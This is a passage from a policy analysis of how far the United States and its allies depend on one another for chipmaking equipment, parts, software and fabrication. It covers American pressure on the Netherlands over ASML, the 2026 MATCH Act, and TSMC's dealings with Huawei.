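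Supplier counts suggest the same conclusion. LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a software vendor's article, puts about 1,350 of ASML's suppliers, or 26 per cent, in North America. That figure is a poor measure of value, since a bracket maker and Zeiss each count as one supplier. It also leaves out the sites in San Diego and Wilton because ASML owns them.

The value of American parts is a poor measure of dependence on them, because the lack of even a cheap one could delay a whole machine. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain very sophisticated parts that only American firms make.

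### What allied fabs would lose, and how soon

An average fab contains about 1,200 tools, according to the CSIS study *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024). TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy many of their tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In its annual filings, TSMC warns investors that it relies on a limited number of suppliers for equipment and service.

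American etching and deposition tools have good foreign alternatives. Tokyo Electron, Hitachi and Screen make etching tools in Japan, and SEMES makes some in South Korea. The market leader in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, is ASM, a Dutch company separate from ASML. American inspection tools would be harder to replace, because American firms are strong in every type and some types have hardly any other suppliers. One American and one Israeli company dominate the inspection of wafer-level packaging.

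Japanese substitutes would also help only if Japan allowed their sale. Tokyo Electron's machines contain American parts, so Washington could try to block their sale to a Taiwanese fab, as it now blocks sales of tools to China.

Chipmakers can't put a substitute tool into production as soon as they buy it, because engineers tune each step of a process to particular machines. China's experience suggests how long the switch takes. American Affairs describes Chinese fabs replacing Western tools one generation at a time, starting with 40-nanometre processes and working down to 28, 14 and eventually 7. McGuire puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14 per cent in 2023, and Tom's Hardware reports that it had passed 30 per cent by 2025. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share rose about 8 points a year with heavy state support. Allied chipmakers could buy better substitutes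 than China can make, but they would need them for the finest processes, which tolerate the least error.

In the meantime, they would have to run their American machines without American help. China has already done something similar. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, and according to McGuire every American company stopped its on-site and remote support there. Three years later SMIC South, the most advanced of those fabs, was still running, and it had added capacity and improved its yield, the share of chips that work.

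McGuire attributes this to allied suppliers, whose engineers kept working in Chinese fabs, and wants Washington to make them leave. An allied chipmaker would be in the same situation, since ASML would presumably keep servicing its machines. So losing American service probably would not stop TSMC within weeks or months. But the comparison understates TSMC's vulnerability, because SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips for customers who have few other choices, while TSMC makes much finer ones for customers who pay for high yields. A gradual decline in quality would cost TSMC money long before production stopped.

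ASML's service looks harder to do without. DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's engineers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without them. Both sources argue for a ban on such service, so they have reason to stress its effect. But if they are roughly right, a fab may last only months without Dutch engineers, compared with years without American ones.

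American parts could give Washington a different kind of leverage from American engineers. EUV sources wear out, so if ASML's San Diego factory stopped sending parts to Taiwan and South Korea, the EUV machines there would start to fail, while those in Arizona and Oregon could still get spares. Washington could therefore hurt TSMC without hurting Intel. This would be one of its most selective forms of pressure, although ASML would have strong reasons to resist.

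### What the suspension of design software showed

The other large American input is EDA software. American firms still dominate it, though the design installment of CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that their share is slowly falling. A Taiwanese or Korean fab needs the software as much as a chip designer does, because it has to describe its process in files that the designer's programs can read and check designs against.

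Washington used this leverage against China in 2025. At the end of May, it required the three main EDA firms to obtain licences for sales to China, and they complied within days. They included Siemens EDA, much of whose engineering comes from Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017. Washington withdrew the requirement at the beginning of July as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

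The five-week suspension was too short to show how long a chip industry can last without the software. Installed programs normally keep working until the licence runs out, so a company that had just renewed would have noticed little more than missing updates and support. Designing an advanced chip takes years, so a longer suspension would have caught some companies in the middle of a project. Moving a half-finished design to another supplier's tools would have meant repeating much of the work.

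In the longer term, American controls may create a competitor to US suppliers. Reinsch and Junusova (2025) argue in a CSIS study of design software that the controls push China to develop its own design tools and services. An ally could in principle develop its own tools too, or buy from China. Neither would help much with leading-edge chips soon, because the software has to match TSMC's newest process and the existing suppliers develop theirs together with TSMC.

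TSMC is not currently trying to replace its American suppliers. All About Industries' *Samsung, SK Hynix, and TSMC Adjust Chip Manufacturing Strategies* relays reports that TSMC has excluded Chinese tools from its 2-nanometre fabs in Taiwan and, later, Arizona, and will use only Japanese, American and European ones. It did so because a proposed American law would penalise subsidised chipmakers for buying Chinese equipment. TSMC has thus given up one alternative to American tools to stay on good terms with Washington.

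### Designing American parts out

Some former American officials told Dylan they had worried that the FDPR would lead allied firms to design American components out of their products. Each firm that did so would reduce the harm Washington could do to it later.

Reinsch and colleagues found signs of this in China. Chinese fabs have been replacing American machines one for one with Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and Korean ones, and some buyers avoid American products that the rules still permit because they fear a costly legal mistake. Reinsch and colleagues disclose that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Both would gain from looser controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* objects that China set out to eliminate foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. American machines also still sell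 in China, where the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

Satellites are a closer precedent for what ASML would have to do than a Chinese fab buying a Japanese etching machine instead of an American one, because the fab isn't redesigning anything.

In 1999 the United States put all its satellites and their components under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for exporting weapons. A single listed American part could then prevent a European satellite from launching on a Chinese rocket. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, offered satellites it described as "ITAR-free". The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. A 2007 US government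 study attributed the decline to the export rules, and in a later survey 223 American companies said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products.

The Space Review considers Alcatel the greatest beneficiary of the American policy, since its market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes the connection. Satellite makers' revenue is counted only in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, and the first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005, after most of the American decline. Hoffner blames that decline largely on the collapse of the telecoms boom, which bankrupted several American space companies. By 2013 the American share had recovered to 69 per cent with the rules still in force.

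The market for such satellites was also tiny. In an interview with Satellite News (2011), the head of Thales Alenia Space put it at about one satellite and one payload a year. The main customers for these satellites wanted cheap Chinese launches, and other buyers had little reason to care where the parts came from.

The satellites later turned out to contain controlled American parts. SpaceNews reported that Thales Alenia Space dropped the label and announced that American suppliers had been classifying military-listed components as ordinary commercial ones since about 2000. The State Department accepted that the suppliers were at fault. The company had a strong commercial motive to remove American content and more than ten years to do it, but it failed and did not know it had failed. It still buys American goods, and said at a conference in April 2026 that it spends more than $100 million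 a year in the United States and expects no reduction soon (de Selding, *Thales Alenia Space*).

Designing US parts out of lithography machines would be harder still. The machines contain far more parts, including the light source from San Diego, and the chips inside them would keep them under the FDPR anyway. Replacing the US parts could still let ASML survive a cut-off, which is a better reason to do it than a few sales to China. But ASML would have to pay for years of work that didn't improve its machines, and Washington would probably notice early on.

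### What the United States can make for itself

The American effort to replace allied supplies is much larger, and allied companies are carrying out most of it. TSMC's first fab in Arizona began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed a wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. TSMC planned to start 3-nanometre production at a second fab in 2027 and to make 2-nanometre chips at a third by the end of the decade. In 2025 it said that Arizona would eventually hold about 30 per cent of its capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below. Samsung has been equipping a fab in Taylor, Texas, for 2-nanometre chips, and won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla in 2025.

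Thirty per cent of TSMC's capacity would not cover all American demand for advanced chips. It might well cover demand for AI chips, whose four largest buyers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic in 2025. In an emergency, Washington could give AI chips priority over phone and laptop chips in American fabs. Demand for AI chips is growing fast, so that 12 per cent share will be higher by 2030, but logic dies are still a weaker chokepoint for AI than TSMC's market share suggests.

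These fabs still belong to Taiwanese and Korean companies. TSMC develops its processes in Hsinchu and sends experienced engineers to Arizona. If Taiwan's government called those engineers back, American law would give Washington ways to keep the buildings and machines in use, and the American staff could probably keep a mature process running. But the staff would find it much harder to introduce the next process.

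Intel is the only American company with its own leading-edge process. In 2025 it began volume production in Arizona on that process, 18A, which is roughly comparable to TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometre processes. Intel has historically made chips almost entirely for itself. A company such as Nvidia could not simply send Intel a design meant for TSMC, because each design follows one factory's rules, and adapting it to another's can take a year or more.

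Memory is harder to replace, even though Micron is American. Micron has long made its most advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a dispute with Taiwan could also interrupt some of its supply. Its first new fab in Idaho was due to produce wafers in 2027, and the company plans to package HBM in the United States later. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana for 2028, but the memory dies would come from South Korea. Micron had 18 per cent of the HBM market in mid-2026, so the United States would need several years of construction to replace even half of the Korean supply.

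Packaging has held back the Arizona fabs too. TSMC had to send wafers from Arizona to Taiwan to be packaged into finished AI chips, so the United States still depended on Taiwan for chips made in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a large plant near TSMC's in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028. TSMC has also announced packaging plants in Arizona. Packaging needs fewer and simpler machines than fabrication, so it is probably the first allied step that Washington could replace.

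### American fabs still need ASML

Every one of these fabs uses Dutch machines, so moving fabs to Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan but no less dependent on the Netherlands. Intel is the most dependent on ASML's newest product, High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns than ordinary EUV. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported in 2026 that Intel was using it for a logic chip in volume production, while TSMC was still preparing to do so. ASML has 14 customer support sites in the United States, according to its *Working in the US*. *Our business strategy* profiles an ASML engineer in Chandler, Arizona, who gets customers' EUV machines running again.

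In a dispute, ASML's engineers in Arizona might well stay at work, since they live under American law and Washington could press the local subsidiary. Spare parts from Europe would be the weak point. Deliveries of new machines would also stop, but ASML shipped only 48 EUV systems in 2025, and customers already wait a long time for them.

McGuire cites a 2024 estimate by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. The chief executive had a commercial interest in making them sound hard to copy. Reuters has since reported that former ASML engineers in China have built a prototype EUV machine, but a prototype is a long way from a product. Even with EUV already in production, ASML needed almost ten years to develop High-NA.

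The United States would start well ahead of China, because it has the light source, the Wilton plant and many of ASML's engineers. Its main gap is the optics. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of mirrors and lenses, and ASML acknowledges that it would effectively have no business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. An American rival would also need Zeiss's cooperation, or have to learn to polish mirrors to within an atom's width. Germany therefore has leverage too, because an American plan to replace ASML could fail for lack of optics even if the Dutch gave in. For DUV machines the United States could turn to Nikon, though ASML makes about 90 per cent of the immersion type.

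Two American start-ups are working on parts of the problem. xLight, in California, wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator that could serve several lithography machines at once. The Commerce Department announced in December 2025 that it would invest up to $150 million in the company. If xLight succeeds, ASML's machines would use its light, so it would strengthen an American input without replacing the Dutch one. Substrate, in San Francisco, has a more ambitious plan to print chips with X-rays, using its own machines in its own fabs. It announced in 2025 that it hoped to be in production by 2028. It has printed very fine test patterns, but production also requires the machine to align dozens of layers on thousands of wafers a day with very few errors. ASML took much longer to achieve that than to produce its first good images.

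### Who gets there first

A complete break would hurt the United States sooner, because its AI companies need a constant flow of memory and packaged chips, while allied fabs would decline gradually without American service. Among the allies, ASML would be hurt soonest, because it needs a new American light source for every EUV machine it sells. Over the next five years the balance will probably shift towards the United States, because Washington is paying to replace Taiwanese fabrication and packaging and some Korean memory, while the allies have no comparable programme to replace American inspection tools, design software or light sources. American dependence on Dutch lithography will hardly change in that time, so Dutch leverage should outlast Taiwan's.

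The times below are how long it would take to obtain large quantities of a substitute good enough for leading AI chips. Only the figure for EUV machines starts from a published estimate. The others are rough inferences from rival products, construction plans and China's experience.

| Input | Supplier | Who needs it | Estimated time to replace | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | ASML in San Diego, with Trumpf's laser | ASML and every fab with EUV machines | 3 to 7 years outside the United States | Poor: inferred from the original development |
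| DUV light source | ASML in San Diego | ASML and nearly every fab | 1 to 3 years | Poor: a Japanese rival exists, but its spare capacity is uncertain |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | 2 to 5 years | Fair: strong Japanese and Dutch rivals, and China's record with older processes |
| Inspection tools | KLA and other American firms | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | 5 years or more | Poor: few rivals to judge from |
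| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Chip designers and fabs everywhere | 5 to 10 years | Poor: the 2025 suspension was too short to tell |
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss's optics | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, Micron | 7 to 15 years | Fair: an interested party's estimate for China, lowered for American advantages |
| Leading-edge logic for AI | TSMC in Taiwan | Nvidia and other American designers | 2 to 5 years | Fair: based on company plans, which often slip |
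| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | Nvidia and other American designers | 4 to 8 years | Fair to poor: few American plants and fast-growing demand |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC in Taiwan | Nvidia and other American designers | 2 to 4 years | Fair: based on plants planned or under construction |

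## What American pressure on the Netherlands and ASML has achieved

Long replacement times give a government leverage in a bargain only if that government is willing to use it. Washington's dispute with the Netherlands over ASML is the longest record of how an allied government responds to American pressure over chips. Since 2018 the Dutch have given way on one type of lithography machine after another, usually within a year, although ASML sold many machines to China in the meantime.

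### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply, so the first Trump administration had to persuade the Dutch to stop the sale. According to Reuters, American officials held several rounds of talks with the Dutch, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the government, and the White House showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report during his visit in July 2019. The Dutch government then let the licence lapse. Stanciuc notes that ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China.

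American export law played little part in this decision. It cost ASML little at the time because it concerned a single machine, but it closed a market that might have become large. The later disputes were about DUV immersion machines, which Chinese fabs were already buying in large numbers.

### Immersion machines, 2022 to 2024

An immersion machine prints with 193-nanometre light through a film of water. Chipmakers use these machines for chips from 40 nanometres down to 7, so a country without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips, but at a higher cost.

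In October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt equivalent controls. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose changes on her country, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised immersion machines with Prime Minister Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither government published.

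The rules that followed sort immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns each new pattern with the one beneath it (lower is better). Dylan sets out which ASML models each rule covered.

| Date | Government | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion, overlay up to 1.5 nm (NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i) |
| October 2023 | United States | Immersion, overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm (including NXT:1970i, 1980i), if meant for advanced chips |
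| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same overlay range, under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Washington first claimed jurisdiction over Dutch immersion machines in October 2023, using a zero threshold for American content. That threshold does not apply if the exporting country has its own controls on the machine. The Dutch government added the same machines to its export control list eleven months later and regained the power to decide on each sale, but only by agreeing to restrict what Washington wanted restricted. The December 2024 rules exempted shipments from the Netherlands, so they matter to ASML mainly when a company in a country without an exemption, such as South Korea or Taiwan, wants to resell an ASML machine to China.

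Chinese fabs used the delay in the Dutch controls to stock up on ASML's machines. The June 2023 controls took effect in September, but the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted models until January 2024. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Its share of immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent over the same period and reached 70 per cent in 2024.

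For two years after Washington won Dutch agreement in principle, China bought more from ASML than before. The controls still cut Chinese fabs off from the most precise models. But if the aim was to keep China from acquiring immersion machines, the United States secured legal restrictions well before they had much practical effect. China still made up nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China's share to be about 20 per cent in 2026. Some of that fall must come from the AI boom, which has raised sales to other customers.

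Japan's experience was similar. It took part in the January 2023 negotiations and that July restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment, a longer list than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make more kinds of tool. Tokyo Electron's sales to China still grew, to more than 40 per cent of its revenue in the year to March 2024, as Chinese fabs bought many tools for older processes. Japan received an exemption alongside the Netherlands in December 2024. It now faces the same demands from Congress, which would affect Nikon and Canon as well as Tokyo Electron.

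### What former officials told Dylan

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, a May 2026 preview of a longer paper, draws on Dylan's interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations over immersion machines. It treats ASML as the most favourable case for the idea that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, so if ASML did not help the Dutch, countries with weaker chokepoints should expect even less benefit from theirs.

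Dylan coded the officials' answers on three matters, including whether the Netherlands would have restricted immersion machines on the same timetable without American pressure. The answers supported the conclusion that it would not have. One former American official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch government had grown warier of China by then, but it was more concerned about Dutch imports from China than about ASML's sales there. It also had good economic reasons not to restrict ASML, which spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

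Officials on both sides attributed Dutch leverage to ASML, but also to factors unrelated to chokepoints. The Dutch had a small group of officials who knew the technology well enough to argue with the Americans on detail. Rutte and his national security adviser followed the subject personally. The government and ASML worked closely, even joining calls with the Americans together.

That partnership broke down in late 2023. The extent of ASML's sales to China surprised the Dutch government. American officials complained to Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, and one of them recalls that Wennink blamed the Dutch government. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that November.

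The former American officials agreed that Washington could easily have imposed the FDPR on Dutch machines from the beginning. It held back mainly because they valued alliances, though some had also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Biden had come to office promising to repair alliances, and Sullivan has said publicly of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". None of the former officials mentioned the risk that the Dutch would retaliate. In hindsight, several thought they should have pushed harder and sooner.

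According to these accounts, Washington held back because it wanted to keep an ally's goodwill. How much it values that goodwill depends a good deal on who is president, but the second Trump administration has not withdrawn the Dutch exemption, and the current attempt to override it comes from Congress.

The study has limits. Dylan does not state how many people took part, so "not a single" official could mean none of three people or none of fifteen. The officials were also describing their decisions years later, when they knew that the Dutch had complied and had not retaliated, which makes the risk look smaller than it may have looked in 2022. And people who held back out of fear seldom say so if they can cite principle instead.

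A more serious limit of this case is that the Dutch and American governments both broadly wanted to keep China from making advanced chips. They argued about how fast to act and which companies should bear the cost, which gave the Dutch little reason to threaten an EUV embargo or the Americans to expect one.

### What the Dutch got in return

The Dutch did get some of what they wanted. In October 2022 Washington restricted its own companies first, and Lam Research suffered most. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said that month that allies had wanted to see the United States put "skin in the game", and called the controls a "down payment". The controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs make up for the EUV machines they could not buy.

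Dylan discounts this as evidence of Dutch leverage, because Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. Washington surely did expect that, but it could also have gone first, at its own companies' expense, to persuade the Dutch to follow. One former official described the decision as a bet on getting Dutch agreement quickly. American toolmakers lost sales for months while their foreign competitors went on selling.

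The delay before the Dutch controls is harder to interpret. Five months passed between the deal and the Dutch rule, and about seven more before ASML stopped shipping the best immersion models. Dylan learned that the two governments had agreed this timetable in advance, which suggests the delay was not stalling. But the timetable was part of the bargain, and Washington would have been unlikely to choose a slow start that gave Chinese buyers warning if it could have dictated the terms.

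The Dutch licences of September 2023 seem to have allowed more than Washington thought it had agreed to. A former American official recalled that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with Wennink in November, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i. An ally that issues its own licences can evidently depart from an unpublished deal for a few months before the Americans notice.

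Dylan also considers whether the zero threshold suited the Dutch, since it let them tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice. It may have helped for a while, but the Dutch government adopted the same limit into its own law in September 2024, and after that it could hardly blame the Americans alone.

The Dutch therefore had some influence over timing and how the two sides shared the cost, but they did not keep the right to freely sell any type of machine that Washington was determined to stop.

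### The MATCH Act

The next round of pressure began in Congress, where members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Senator Ricketts, a Republican, led the Senate bill, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was among the co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House version on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

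The Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and the Chinese fabs that they want to restrict. Negotiations with allies begin at once.
2. After 150 days they certify whether each ally has adopted controls with the same practical effect. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is making verifiable progress.
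3. If an ally has not done so, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to its machines, directly or by restricting the American components inside them.
4. If the ally later adopts matching controls, the department may lift the American ones. It must restore them if the ally then weakens its own.

The controls would apply to the listed machines in nearly all of China, and to almost anything bound for the listed fabs that American law can reach, including any foreign product with more than zero per cent American content. The version before the US House of Representatives counts only controlled American content, but the Senate version omits the word "controlled". A Dutch machine whose only American parts were ordinary cables and pumps would therefore be exempt from this provision in the House bill but covered by it in the Senate bill. The difference may matter little in practice,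 because both bills also cover machines that contain a chip presumed to come from a plant with American tools.

The only fabs in China that the Senate bill exempts from the countrywide ban are existing ones owned by companies headquartered elsewhere. This protects the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, and gives South Korea and Taiwan less reason to join the Dutch in opposing the bill.

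Parts of the House version seem to respond to the events of autumn 2023. American controls would return within 60 days if an ally weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", which fairly describes what the Dutch did with ASML's licences. BIS would also have to write to the heads of allied toolmakers, explaining what American law required of them and the penalties for breaking it, so Washington would be dealing with ASML directly, whatever the Dutch government thought. The House version would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

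Servicing may matter as much as new sales, since the machines already in China need regular maintenance. The Senate bill would require a licence to service machines at the listed fabs, which the department would have to refuse. Negotiators have since softened this provision. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The change helps ASML, but it would also let Washington influence how well some of China's fabs run by granting or refusing permission for each service visit.

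### The arguments for and against the bill

FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. If Dutch or Japanese companies may sell to a Chinese fab but American companies may not, the United States gives up revenue and gains little security. The sponsors say in the Senate bill that adversaries are exploiting such gaps, and ASML's sales in 2023 and 2024 support that claim. The sponsors also say that a negotiated agreement, with incentives for the ally, would be the best and most lasting solution, so their draft treats the FDPR as the fallback.

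American toolmakers would benefit too. The House version forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. Congress can reasonably care about that, but the provision makes the bill harder to present purely as a matter of collective security.

The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach into other countries, because it regards export controls as each country's own decision. It has long said that its own controls are among the strictest in Europe. It also objects that the bill covers too much. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the restrictions would extend to technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in publicising the quarrel. Sjoerdsma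 has a point about a countrywide ban, which would also stop sales to fabs that make simple chips for cars and appliances. His objection is weaker for immersion machines, because the same machine can print 40-nanometre or 7-nanometre chips.

A third argument is that the bill would be self-defeating. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. The Dutch parliament made a similar case in a letter to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) summarises the letter as a warning that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect. Dassen has an obvious interest in making this claim. The rise of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 is consistent with it, though China is furthest behind in lithography.

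Estimates of the sales ASML could lose under the MATCH Act differ by about a factor of two. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion at risk. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML's sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that pace held for a year, China's share of about a fifth would come to about €9 billion, so the higher estimate is close to all of ASML's Chinese business and JPMorgan's is roughly half of it.

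Either loss would hurt ASML much less than losing the light sources from San Diego, so the company would almost certainly comply if the bill became law. Open resistance would have to come from the Dutch government.

### The Dutch refusal, November and December 2026

Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington in June to lobby against the bill but did not stop it. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes this as the second such trip by Dutch ministers within a short time. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and would still try to keep it from taking effect if it did.

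The day before, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The location may have been a coincidence of scheduling, but it would have reminded Washington that China is also a large customer of the Dutch.

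This time the Dutch also looked for allies before the Americans acted. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise beside President Macron in Paris. The Dutch news agency ANP points out in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) that the bill would also harm France, which has a large chip industry. Jetten intends to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026), and has announced a direct appeal to Congress.

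The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) quotes a headline saying that Brussels is weighing retaliation, for which the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. But in the statements above, no minister threatened to withhold EUV machines or the engineers who maintain them. The Dutch have answered the most direct American challenge so far with speeches, letters and visits. This fits what Dylan's interviewees remembered from 2022 to 2024, and it suggests that the Dutch still see ASML more as a company to protect than as a weapon.

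Congress grew more willing to restrict chip exports in November because of a spy scandal at Nvidia that had nothing to do with the Netherlands. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on the growing consensus after the scandal.

Since July the bill's supporters had been trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything attached to it is hard to stop. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his consent. His was the last agreement the supporters needed, since the leaders of both chambers had already given theirs, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي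 للصين*.

As of 5 December, the MATCH Act is not law. Congress still has to vote on the defence package it is attached to, which ANP expects in mid-December, and the president has to sign it. ANP puts the chance of defeat at almost nil as long as the act stays in the package. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's own initiative, 葉 reports, which could be a way of avoiding blame or a sign that the administration would apply the law with some flexibility. The bill has so far been changed on servicing and on negotiating with allies before American controls apply, which الاقتصادية describes as a limited gain for the toolmakers. European lobbying may have contributed to these changes, but companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron had their own reasons to ask for them.

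If Trump signs the package at the end of December and the final text keeps the Senate's deadlines, the Dutch would have until the end of May 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until late August with the extension. They could write the American restrictions into Dutch law, as they did in September 2024, which would keep the licensing decisions in The Hague, at least on paper. To keep Sjoerdsma's promise to prevent the law from taking effect, the government would probably have to order ASML to ignore American law, and the company would then have to disobey one government or the other. European governments did much the same in 1982, when they told their companies to carry on with the Soviet pipeline.

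## What American pressure on Taiwan and South Korea has achieved

Neither Taipei nor Seoul has yet told a chipmaker to ignore American export law. Both rely on the United States for defence and have also faced American tariffs since 2025, so it is harder than in the Dutch case to tell which kind of pressure worked.

### TSMC gives up Huawei

On 15 May 2020 BIS announced a rule that extended American export controls to chips made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei (Fortune, 2024). It shipped the last chips already in production by mid-September, when a 120-day grace period ended. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019.

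The loss had little visible effect on TSMC's revenue, which rose in Taiwan dollars by 25 per cent in 2020 and another 18.5 per cent in 2021, because Apple, AMD and others wanted the capacity. Washington had asked TSMC to drop a customer it could replace within months, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a demand that did it lasting harm.

American officials had been urging TSMC to build in the United States, and it announced its first Arizona fab, a $12 billion project, on the same day as the rule. The investment did not win TSMC a special exemption for its sales to Huawei, since the grace period applied to every foundry.

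Dependence on American protection probably wasn't the decisive reason allied chipmakers stopped supplying Huawei. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had no American protection to lose but needed American tools. In September 2020 it also said it would follow the rule and asked Washington for a licence to keep supplying Huawei.

### The chips in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B AI accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says the company told the American and Taiwanese authorities that month that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted buyer. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024.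 heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020. Both accounts can be true if Sophgo deceived TSMC.

Washington obtained much closer checks on TSMC's customers, partly through Taiwanese law, before penalising anyone. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to halt some shipments to other Chinese customers, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The foundry presumption followed in January 2025, and that June Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers.

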